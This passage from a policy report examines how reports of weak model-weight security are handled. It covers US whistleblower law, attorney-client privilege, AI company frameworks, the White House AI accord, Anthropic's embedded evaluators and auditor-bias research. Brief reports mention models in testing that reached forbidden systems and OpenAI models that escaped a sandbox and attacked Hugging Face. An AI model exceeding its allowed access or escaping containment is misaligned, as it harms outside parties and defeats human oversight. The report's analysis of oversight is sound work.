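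Borges's lawyer, Debra Katz, complained in the same interview that OSC had passed his disclosure to another agency instead of investigating it, but section 1213 requires OSC to pass it on. Her other complaint, that OSC hadn't investigated the alleged retaliation against him, is stronger because OSC must investigate that itself. OSC contacted her for more information after the interview. Borges also recalled that one of the people named in his disclosure had taken part in the agency's inquiry into it. If he is right, the agency let someone review their own conduct, which section 1213 doesn't expressly forbid.

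A second, anonymous complaint in January 2026 alleged that a former DOGE engineer had told colleagues he had two Social Security databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive, and wanted to use the data at his new employer, a government contractor. The engineer denied wrongdoing. Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the contractor held a "thorough" two-day internal investigation and called the claims unsubstantiated. SSA called them false. NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026) reports that SSA's inspector general told Congress on March 6 that the office was reviewing the complaint. That review, a GAO audit, a congressional inquiry and the unions' lawsuit were all still under way in March 2026.

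### Who can dismiss the investigators

When President Trump removed the inspectors general in January 2025, he ignored a law that requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September 2025, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the removals were unlawful, but she declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because the president could give notice and remove them again a month later. The law can therefore delay a dismissal and require the president to explain it, but it can't keep an inspector general in office.

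The law gave the Special Counsel stronger protection. A president may remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger in February 2025 without giving any of those reasons. A district judge ruled for Dellinger, but an appeals court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case, and he dropped his challenge. Borges's disclosure six months later was addressed to an acting Special Counsel, Jamieson Greer, who was also the US Trade Representative. A cabinet member whom the president could replace was therefore responsible for deciding whether another part of the administration had investigated itself reasonably.

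Inspectors general have also published less since the removals. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, found that inspectors general of cabinet departments issued on average 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. Timidity could explain the drop, but so could staff shortages. Katz and Alms also report that the new inspector general at Veterans Affairs had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she now audits.

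Political appointees can still produce damaging findings. In September 2026 the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General, led by a former Republican congressman, published a *Report of Investigation* (2026) on Lori Chavez-DeRemer, Trump's former labor secretary. NPR's *4 things investigators learned about the dysfunction at Trump's Labor Department* (2026) reports that the office interviewed 53 people, obtained hotel door-lock records and found merit in all the original complaints about her conduct. She had resigned in April, the day before investigators were due to interview her. The case is good evidence that such an office will pursue a cabinet secretary, but because she had already resigned when the report came out, it is weaker evidence that the office would publish against one still in power.

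Neither security inquiry fits this pattern neatly. The NLRB's board, not the president, appoints its inspector general. The SSA had an acting inspector general in March 2026, who lacked the standing that comes from Senate confirmation.

### How a company investigates a report

If an engineer reports that she thinks too many people can copy her company's model weights, the company has no equivalent of the government's Special Counsel to send her report to the chief executive and demand an answer. What happens to the report depends largely on the company's own rules.

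If a company's shares trade on a US exchange, section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may give an employee a way to report a security concern. The board must have an audit committee of directors who take no fees from the company beyond their board pay. The committee must set up a way to receive complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, and employees must be able to use it confidentially and anonymously. Most companies meet this requirement with a hotline that accepts complaints of every kind.

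Her complaint is about access permissions, however, which section 301 doesn't clearly cover. In 2024 a federal judge read similar words narrowly in the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds, holding that "internal accounting controls" means controls over financial accounting, not cybersecurity. A company can still send serious security complaints to its audit committee, but the law probably doesn't require it to.

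In a typical large company, a compliance officer reads the hotline report and passes anything serious to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. The general counsel may send a routine complaint to the security team, but may take a complaint to the audit committee if it accuses a senior executive or could lead to a lawsuit. The committee can hire its own law firm, and section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act obliges the company to pay. The law firm interviews staff, hires security specialists to examine logs and laptops, and reports to the committee, sometimes only orally.

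Whoever sorts the complaints therefore has a lot of power. A general counsel usually reports to the chief executive, and may have approved the public statements about security that the engineer's report contradicts. If he classes her complaint as a technical disagreement, it goes back to the access team, and the audit committee might never hear of it.

### Privilege and the law firm's client

Companies put lawyers in charge of these investigations partly because of attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers secret when seeking legal advice. In *Upjohn* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to employees' answers to company lawyers during an internal investigation. The usual argument for the privilege is that a company will look harder for its own mistakes if its opponents in court can't read what it finds.

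The privilege belongs to the company. Lawyers normally begin an interview by telling the employee that they represent the company and that only the company can decide whether to pass on what the employee says. When an audit committee hires the firm, the committee is the client, which puts some distance between the lawyers and management. The firm doesn't work for the engineer or the public in either case. It owes its client honest advice, and the client may very much want to know the truth, but the client decides who else hears it. A firm that hopes for more work from the company has the same financial interest as the auditors and assessors described earlier. A firm that will later defend the company in court also fails the SEC's test about advocates.

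Legal privilege protects communications, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a lawyer how many accounts can read a model's weights, that number doesn't become privileged, and neither do existing logs that a lawyer copies.

Reports by security specialists are harder to keep confidential in a lawsuit. After a breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers engaged the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and customers who were suing asked for the report. In 2020 a court ordered the bank to hand it over. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for such work, and the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report without any lawsuit. A cautious company could respond by letting fewer people read such a report or by not asking for a written one. Either choice protects the company in court but makes it harder for its engineers to learn what went wrong.

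Publication carries a legal risk too, since a company that releases a privileged report usually gives up the right to withhold it from people who sue. The safest course is often a one-line statement that an investigation found no evidence of a problem. Readers of such a statement can't tell what the investigators examined, so they can hardly estimate how likely the investigators were to find a flaw. For example, the contractor spent two days investigating the thumb drive. That might be enough time to check whether someone had uploaded a large database to the company's network, but it would be much less useful for finding out what he had at home.

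### Taking the matter outside the company

An engineer who distrusts her employer can send a tip to the SEC, anonymously if she has a lawyer. If the tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays her between 10% and 30% of what it collects. Internal auditors and compliance staff can usually claim an award only after reporting inside the company and waiting 120 days, which gives the company the first chance to act.

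Because the SEC's role is to protect investors, the engineer would need evidence that the company had misled them, for example by claiming that only a handful of people could access the weights. Evidence of weak security alone would not be enough. In the SolarWinds case, the judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims but let it pursue the claim that the company had misdescribed its security on its website. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the description was false.

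The False Claims Act applies when a company charges the government money under false pretences. A military contractor that gives itself a perfect score for security, knowing that it hasn't met half the requirements, may be liable each time it sends an invoice. An employee who knows this can sue on the government's behalf. She files the case under seal, which keeps it hidden from the public and the company, and gives her evidence to the Justice Department. The department has at least 60 days to investigate, and judges often extend this to a year or more. The department can demand documents and testimony before deciding whether to take over the case or leave her to continue alone. A company that loses owes three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each false claim. The employee gets 15% to 25% of the money if the government joins the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

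A whistleblower suing under the False Claims Act has to show that the company's statement was false, that the company knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. She doesn't have to show that anyone broke in. This helps in security cases, because a false claim about safeguards is much easier to prove than a theft that left no logs. The Act does nothing about a company that admits its security is poor. The future of these suits is also uncertain, because a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that the Constitution doesn't allow private people to bring them, and the case went to appeal.

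### Whether the employee was right

Many of these procedures were designed to protect employees or punish fraud, and they can reach a decision without establishing whether a system is secure. A report can be a protected disclosure, meaning that the law forbids retaliation for it, even if it is wrong, as long as the employee reasonably believed it. *Raiszadeh v. DHS* (2026) concerns a Department of Homeland Security employee who told its inspector general about an unsecured safe, and who said that her managers then gave her a poor rating and decided to dismiss her. An administrative judge ruled against her, finding that she couldn't have reasonably believed that the law protected her report. The appeals board disagreed. The dispute was about her belief, so she could win without showing that anything had gone missing from the safe.

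An employer can treat an employee lawfully even if the employee's security warning is correct. An agency may have lawful grounds to dismiss an employee whose warning is accurate, for instance because he missed months of work. A company's law firm might correctly conclude that nobody retaliated against an engineer who lodged a warning, without ever counting the accounts that can read the model's weights. If the company then announces that an outside investigation has cleared it, readers could easily take this as a finding about security.

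Under the U.S. Code section *Powers and functions of the Office of Special Counsel*, OSC investigates retaliation itself but forwards the substance of a disclosure to the agency. So an employee who reports a dangerous system and is then fired can get an outside investigation of the dismissal, but the agency that runs the system investigates the danger. Borges has both kinds of claim, so OSC could find that SSA forced him out unlawfully without anyone learning who had opened the cloud copy.

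## How AI companies organise security review and reporting

An engineer who thinks too many people can copy her company's model weights depends mostly on arrangements the company designed for itself. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which outlines what those arrangements should contain. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies have to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

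### The four layers of the White House accord

Each company promised four layers of checks, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems.
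2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that managers act on them.

This familiar design is roughly the three lines model with an outside auditor added, and only its list of dangers is specific to AI.

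That list is a problem for the engineer because it covers what models might do, not who might steal them. The emphasis is understandable given recent events. Infosecurity Magazine reports that three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems they weren't supposed to, including four cases at Anthropic. But an auditor could follow the accord fully without counting the accounts that can read the weights. A generous reader might include weight security under "cybersecurity", though the sentence containing that word is about models' abilities.

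The accord also leaves out most of the rules that make an outside audit useful. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it sets no auditor qualifications, no test of independence, no required methods and no duty to publish. It also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious, and it has no penalty for a company that ignores the whole agreement. FedRAMP, by comparison, has rules on the qualifications and independence of the firms that assess cloud services.

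Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how a company could exploit this. The company hires a firm that helped design its safeguards, agrees a narrow scope, and receives a favourable report that customers take for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but her example fairly reflects what the accord permits.

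Some officials seem to want more than self-policing. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify and enforce compliance. He said officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done the work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The accord does not assign any agency to verify or enforce compliance.

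### The deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. In a weaker commitment, the companies "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance, in the White House's words as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

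Oddly, the auditors arrive up to a month before the companies need to have any standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. An auditor who arrives early could help write better standards, but would later be judging controls built to a design they had influenced. That would be a form of self-review, even though the auditor comes from outside the company.

### Who owns security and who checks it

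OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had parts of this structure before the accord. Each has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers from its models it watches for and which safeguards it will use, including security for the weights. The frameworks, together with the annual reports that Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta file with the SEC, give this picture:

| Company | Who runs security | Who inside the company checks the safeguards | Which board body hears about it |
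|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security department | Safety Advisory Group, senior staff who advise management | Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Security department | Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework | The whole board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors |
| Google DeepMind | Google's and DeepMind's security teams | Internal safety councils | Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee |
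| Meta | Security department | Senior managers who review models against the framework | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee |

Nearly all the people in the third column are managers or advisers to managers. They can challenge the security department, but they share its chief executive and its interest in releasing the next model. The overlap is especially clear at Anthropic, where the Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide whether safeguards are good enough and also oversees compliance with the policy that requires them.

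Some of these documents call for outside checks of security. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for outside auditors to validate security controls regularly. Versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2024 and 2025 called for independent testing by expert "red teams", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Google DeepMind's framework grades security on a scale developed at the research organisation RAND, in which each higher level should stop a more capable thief, and this at least gives an assessor something definite to test. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, was looser. If a model crossed the critical threshold, at which development would stop, Meta promised to limit access to a small number of experts and to guard against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. An assessor would struggle to show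 that a company had failed this standard, because it depends partly on what is commercially practicable.

The companies' board committees also differ. OpenAI's committee exists to oversee safety and security, so security should get its full attention. At Alphabet and Meta, the committee responsible for security also oversees the accounts and legal compliance, but it has the advantage of hearing from the company's internal auditors. Listed companies must also describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cybersecurity. Anthropic would have to do the same if it listed, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that in early November the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month.

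The four frameworks don't include the reviewers' findings. They specify which committee would be told if several hundred accounts could read the model weights, but not whether anyone has counted the accounts.

### Where an employee's report goes

If the engineer's managers ignore her, she can turn to the company's whistleblowing policy, though some companies haven't published one. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, the first developer of the most advanced ("frontier") models to do so. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders had complained a few months earlier that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before going to regulators, which OpenAI denied. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published one by late January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising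 Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. One AI company, which AIWI's founder wouldn't name, sent a cease-and-desist letter in response to AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies.

OpenAI's first reporting policy was three pages long and covered suspected breaches of the law or the employee handbook. Staff could report anonymously, but reports went through the legal team. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced it with a 13-page version that has a compliance team coordinate reports and adds a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which includes violations of the Preparedness Framework. Weak protection for model weights could fall into this category. Subject-matter experts review these reports first, followed by senior leadership and possibly the board's Safety and Security Committee. The employee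 gets an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days.

AIWI couldn't tell whether the subject-matter experts come from inside or outside OpenAI. This would matter a lot to the engineer, because the internal experts on her complaint may be the access team.

Anthropic's policy is narrower because it covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A report about weight security would probably qualify, since protecting the weights is one of that policy's main subjects, but a report about customer records might not. Under that policy, staff can anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of a possible breach, the company must investigate, and the officer tells the board about serious cases. The first person to receive a complaint about inadequate safeguards may therefore be the executive who accepted them.

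Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how they handle complaints about senior people. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct go to one or more directors. AIWI found no separate route in OpenAI's new policy for reports about senior leaders, and no way to appeal a decision to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI may have such procedures without having written them into the policy, but an employee considering a complaint against a vice-president will want to know beforehand who will read it.

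#### The trouble with the legal department

Critics of OpenAI's first policy objected mainly to the role of its lawyers. Transformer wrote that the team receiving reports would also have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. For example, a lawyer who reads that several hundred accounts can copy the model weights now knows something that investors or regulators might later use against the company. AIWI quotes advice from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially those the legal department handles.

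Lawyers have the advantage of knowing which problems the law requires a company to report, and an honest general counsel can get executives to listen when an engineer can't. The conflict would also do less harm if the lawyers only passed complaints on to someone else for investigation. OpenAI has moved in that direction by making its compliance team an intermediary, although AIWI says it is still unclear how independent that team is from the legal department and the executives. The new policy also doesn't promise that OpenAI won't use attorney-client privilege to keep an investigation secret.

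AIWI supports its warning with research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But if nine in ten whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up about that share of retaliation cases even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. The same article cites stronger evidence, a Supreme Court ruling that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, which cover tips about securities violations, don't protect people who report only to their employer.

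### Anthropic's outside evaluators

Anthropic has described more fully than other AI companies how outsiders will work inside it. In an essay published on September 12, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators at the company. Anthropic announced two such arrangements over the next five weeks.

The first was with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who would have access comparable to an employee's, speak directly to staff, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

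The second arrangement, on October 15, was with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and its terms are more definite. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

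Those terms are the top tier of three that Anthropic is developing. In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Accenture's arrangement was still at an early stage in October. Anthropic said that METR had broader access and publication rights than all its other evaluators.

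METR's access is mainly for judging the dangers of models, but it could also help with security questions because the evaluators can see incidents and internal practices. The access excludes privileged material, so if Anthropic's lawyers ran the investigation of a suspected theft, METR might learn of the incident but have no right to read the best account of it. How much METR could find out would then depend largely on whether Anthropic handed over the underlying logs.

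#### What METR published in November

Before the October arrangement, METR had begun another review of Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Although the review isn't about security, its result is the best evidence so far of how an evaluator with deep access to a developer behaves. METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and was willing to contradict the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL reports that METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how fast the research was accelerating.

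Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a wider power than the October terms give it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

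His argument would be even stronger for a security review, because a full account of how to reach the weights would help thieves steal them. Outside security reviewers will often have to publish a conclusion and withhold the reasons. They therefore need the right to say that something was redacted and that a finding depends on it, so that readers can see what they are being asked to take on trust. METR had and used this right in November.

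#### Objections to the arrangements

Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, thinks METR's team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have resident teams of examiners and decades of practice, while METR's six newcomers have to deal with the huge volume of documents that employee-level access brings. Krell expects them to find real problems where they have time to look, and expects readers to mistake this for assurance about the rest. He has a point, but the number of people needed depends on the question. One person could find out how many accounts can read a file, but even sixty might be unable to establish that there is no other way to copy it. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was far more enthusiastic in the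 same article and hoped that other developers would copy the arrangement.

The access is also voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and CNA reports that both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as its talks with METR went on, but no law obliges it to keep the evaluators if they publish something damaging, for example in the weeks before a share sale. METR has some leverage because a company that withdrew access would attract bad publicity, but its position is less secure than an inspector general's, let alone a bank examiner's.

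Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In December 2025 they also announced a joint group to bring Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to Accenture's corporate clients, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Accenture's evaluators published a finding that frightened those clients, they would hurt their own firm's sales.

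On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called in a public letter for evaluators with no "other significant commercial business" with the developers they evaluate, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. By that test, Accenture looks like a poor choice. Anthropic similarly says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic financially, but a firm can have a strong interest in pleasing a partner without depending on it.

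Anthropic partly concedes this, saying that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, a point Stanciuc (2026) also notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Accenture will also work with other developers and Anthropic with other evaluators, so two evaluators might eventually examine the same thing and compare answers.

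METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The November reviews are evidence against the idea that those ties make METR lenient.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, American law does not require any of these outside reviews. The main statute is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. A company that promises strict limits on access and then lets several hundred people copy the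 weights could therefore be breaking state law. But SB 53 lets each company decide whether to have outsiders check its compliance.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting certain dangers and violations. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and inform officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any who are accused. AIWI found that OpenAI's 2026 policy didn't explicitly commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports. The Act's protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and mainly concern catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act itself. An engineer who maintains storage systems and finds bad permissions might not qualify, though OpenAI doesn't appear to restrict who can use its channel.

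California's rules on reporting incidents are narrow. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and the report doesn't have to be public. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company wouldn't have to report under that heading if a foreign intelligence service stole its most valuable model and nobody got hurt. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the same limits and an exclusion for safety tests meant that it didn't have to report it, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains.

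New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and doesn't require an outside audit either.

The European Union asks for more on security. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and the machines they run on. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers who sign it set a security goal that specifies the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders, and adopt measures to meet it, such as strict limits on who can access the weights. They also assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring the risk, and give an internal audit function or its equivalent the job of providing assurance that these arrangements work. They report serious cybersecurity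 breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, even if no one has died as a result.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, although the AI Act still applies to it. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, so a developer in Europe could face a reviewer it neither chose nor paid.

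Congress was considering similar powers in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Trahan's sets no binding federal safety standards. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is meant to protect employees whose warnings existing statutes may not cover. The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the weakness in Anthropic's arrangement, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies and developers could not choose or remove them. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

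## Arguments for and against trusting internal reviewers

Until Congress passes such a law, AI companies' own employees will do most of the checking of how well the companies guard their model weights. The case against relying on these reviewers applies even if they are all honest.

### Why honesty isn't enough

Suppose the engineer's managers pass her report about weight access to an honest colleague on another team. If he confirms a serious flaw, he will annoy people he works with every day and might delay a release that his bonus depends on. Thieves may eventually copy the weights if he misses one, but that might not happen for years, and perhaps nobody will connect the theft with his review. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that people choosing between a certain loss now and a possible larger loss later tend to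 risk the larger loss.

"Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence" examines the outside accountants who audit company accounts. It was written after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, turned out to have approved misleading figures. The paper argues that deliberate corruption is probably the exception and that unconscious bias is far more common. Pressure builds gradually, and most professionals don't notice that they have begun to slant their conclusions, a process the paper calls "moral seduction".

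Part of the bias is that people accept evidence for the conclusion they want and look for flaws in evidence against it. The engineer's colleague might take a clean access log at face value, then spend a day finding an innocent explanation for a suspicious one, and he would feel he had reviewed both carefully.

People are also more willing to accept a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. This is a problem for any reviewer who starts from the builders' description of their system and only has to say whether it is acceptable. A reviewer who counted the accounts before reading the access team's explanation would probably be less influenced by it.

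Earlier approvals add to the pressure on reviewers not to object. If a reviewer passes a borderline practice one year and the team goes slightly further the next, objecting would mean admitting that the first approval was a mistake. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor and a client gradually moving into an active cover-up by the fourth year. They offer this as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounting.

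If reviewers' bias is unintentional, several common safeguards are weak. Ethics rules mainly deter people who know they are cheating. Searching for incriminating emails won't help much, because a reviewer with no corrupt intent has nothing incriminating to write. A reviewer's sincere assurance that they were objective is also poor evidence, since experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) suggest that people believe their own biased assessments.

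This argument's weakness is that no single case can refute it. If neither a clean record nor a sincere denial counts in a reviewer's favour, only comparisons between groups of reviewers can show whether the bias exists and how large it is. The 2006 paper concedes that the evidence on whether clients' power to dismiss auditors made audits worse was only indirect, and that studies of consulting fees had conflicting results. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk.

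The argument also applies to outside reviewers, since Andersen was an outside firm. Its internal review group, the Professional Standards Group, made recommendations about the Enron account, but the firm's leaders overruled them. Moore and colleagues conclude that the law should protect such groups. They also think reviewers are most self-critical when they must justify themselves to people whose expertise they respect and whose opinions they can't guess. A vice-president who is known to want a launch doesn't meet the second condition.

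### How NASA got used to a fault

A reviewer with nothing at stake can still share the builders' idea of what is normal. Brundage and colleagues give groupthink as one reason for bringing in outsiders, because people in close teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, for example, experts had grown comfortable with a known fault.

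Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold hot gas inside one of the booster rockets. In the hours before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and NASA launched at 36°F.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedures before the Challenger disaster, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected to find managers who had broken the rules. She called the underlying problem "the normalization of deviance", meaning that an organisation gradually comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal.

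Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how NASA came to accept the O-ring damage that shuttles had been returning with for years. After a bad flight, the next one often showed less damage or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem and understood its causes. Eventually the damage was so common that it seemed normal, and every safe landing seemed to confirm the decision to fly. NASA waived its O-ring requirements to allow for minor erosion. "They continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk," Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*.

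NASA had data that should have alarmed it, but nobody had assembled the figures. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the O-rings in the boosters' field joints had trouble only once in the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth. Wiley Bunn, the quality director at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, admitted that the pattern "just jumps off the page at you" once someone puts the figures together. Bunn reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

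NASA also held a four-stage review before each launch, which was adversarial by design and open to everyone. Vaughan argues that it failed because the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their data and analysis, which she calls "structural secrecy". The whole agency knew about the O-ring problem, but the people who explained it to the reviewers believed the shuttle was safe to fly. In the same way, a company's directors could question their head of security for an hour about the model weights and learn only what the access team thinks.

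The investigators recommended an independent safety office with authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created an office whose head reported directly to the agency's top official, but according to Vaughan it never got direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's separate centres, who were still funded by the activities they oversaw. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because its wing had been struck during launch by a piece of foam. Foam had been coming loose for years, which NASA had also got used to.

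The lesson may matter even more for security, because NASA's engineers could recover the O-rings and measure the damage, while a company whose weights have been stolen might not notice. Years without a known theft are therefore weak evidence that the permissions are safe, though people can easily mistake them for strong evidence.

But two disasters are limited evidence, because every complex organisation lives with known faults, and most of these faults never hurt anyone. NASA did stop flying to fix problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Outsiders didn't prevent the accidents either. An external safety panel had the independence that NASA's own safety staff lacked, but it inspected too rarely, and safety reviewers generally heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious.

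### What insiders can see and do

Internal reviewers avoid the first of that panel's difficulties because they are always there. Gomez and colleagues argue that constant contact with teams shows auditors how safeguards work in practice and whether anyone carries out promised repairs. Suppose a written policy requires two managers to approve each request to read the model weights, but everyone in the office knows that one of them approves the week's requests every Friday without reading them. An outside firm might study the policy for days without finding this out.

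The paper gives the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax as a real example of a case where practice did not follow policy. Equifax had documented its risks and had procedures for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and intruders exploited them. A reviewer who looked only at the documents could have given the company a good report.

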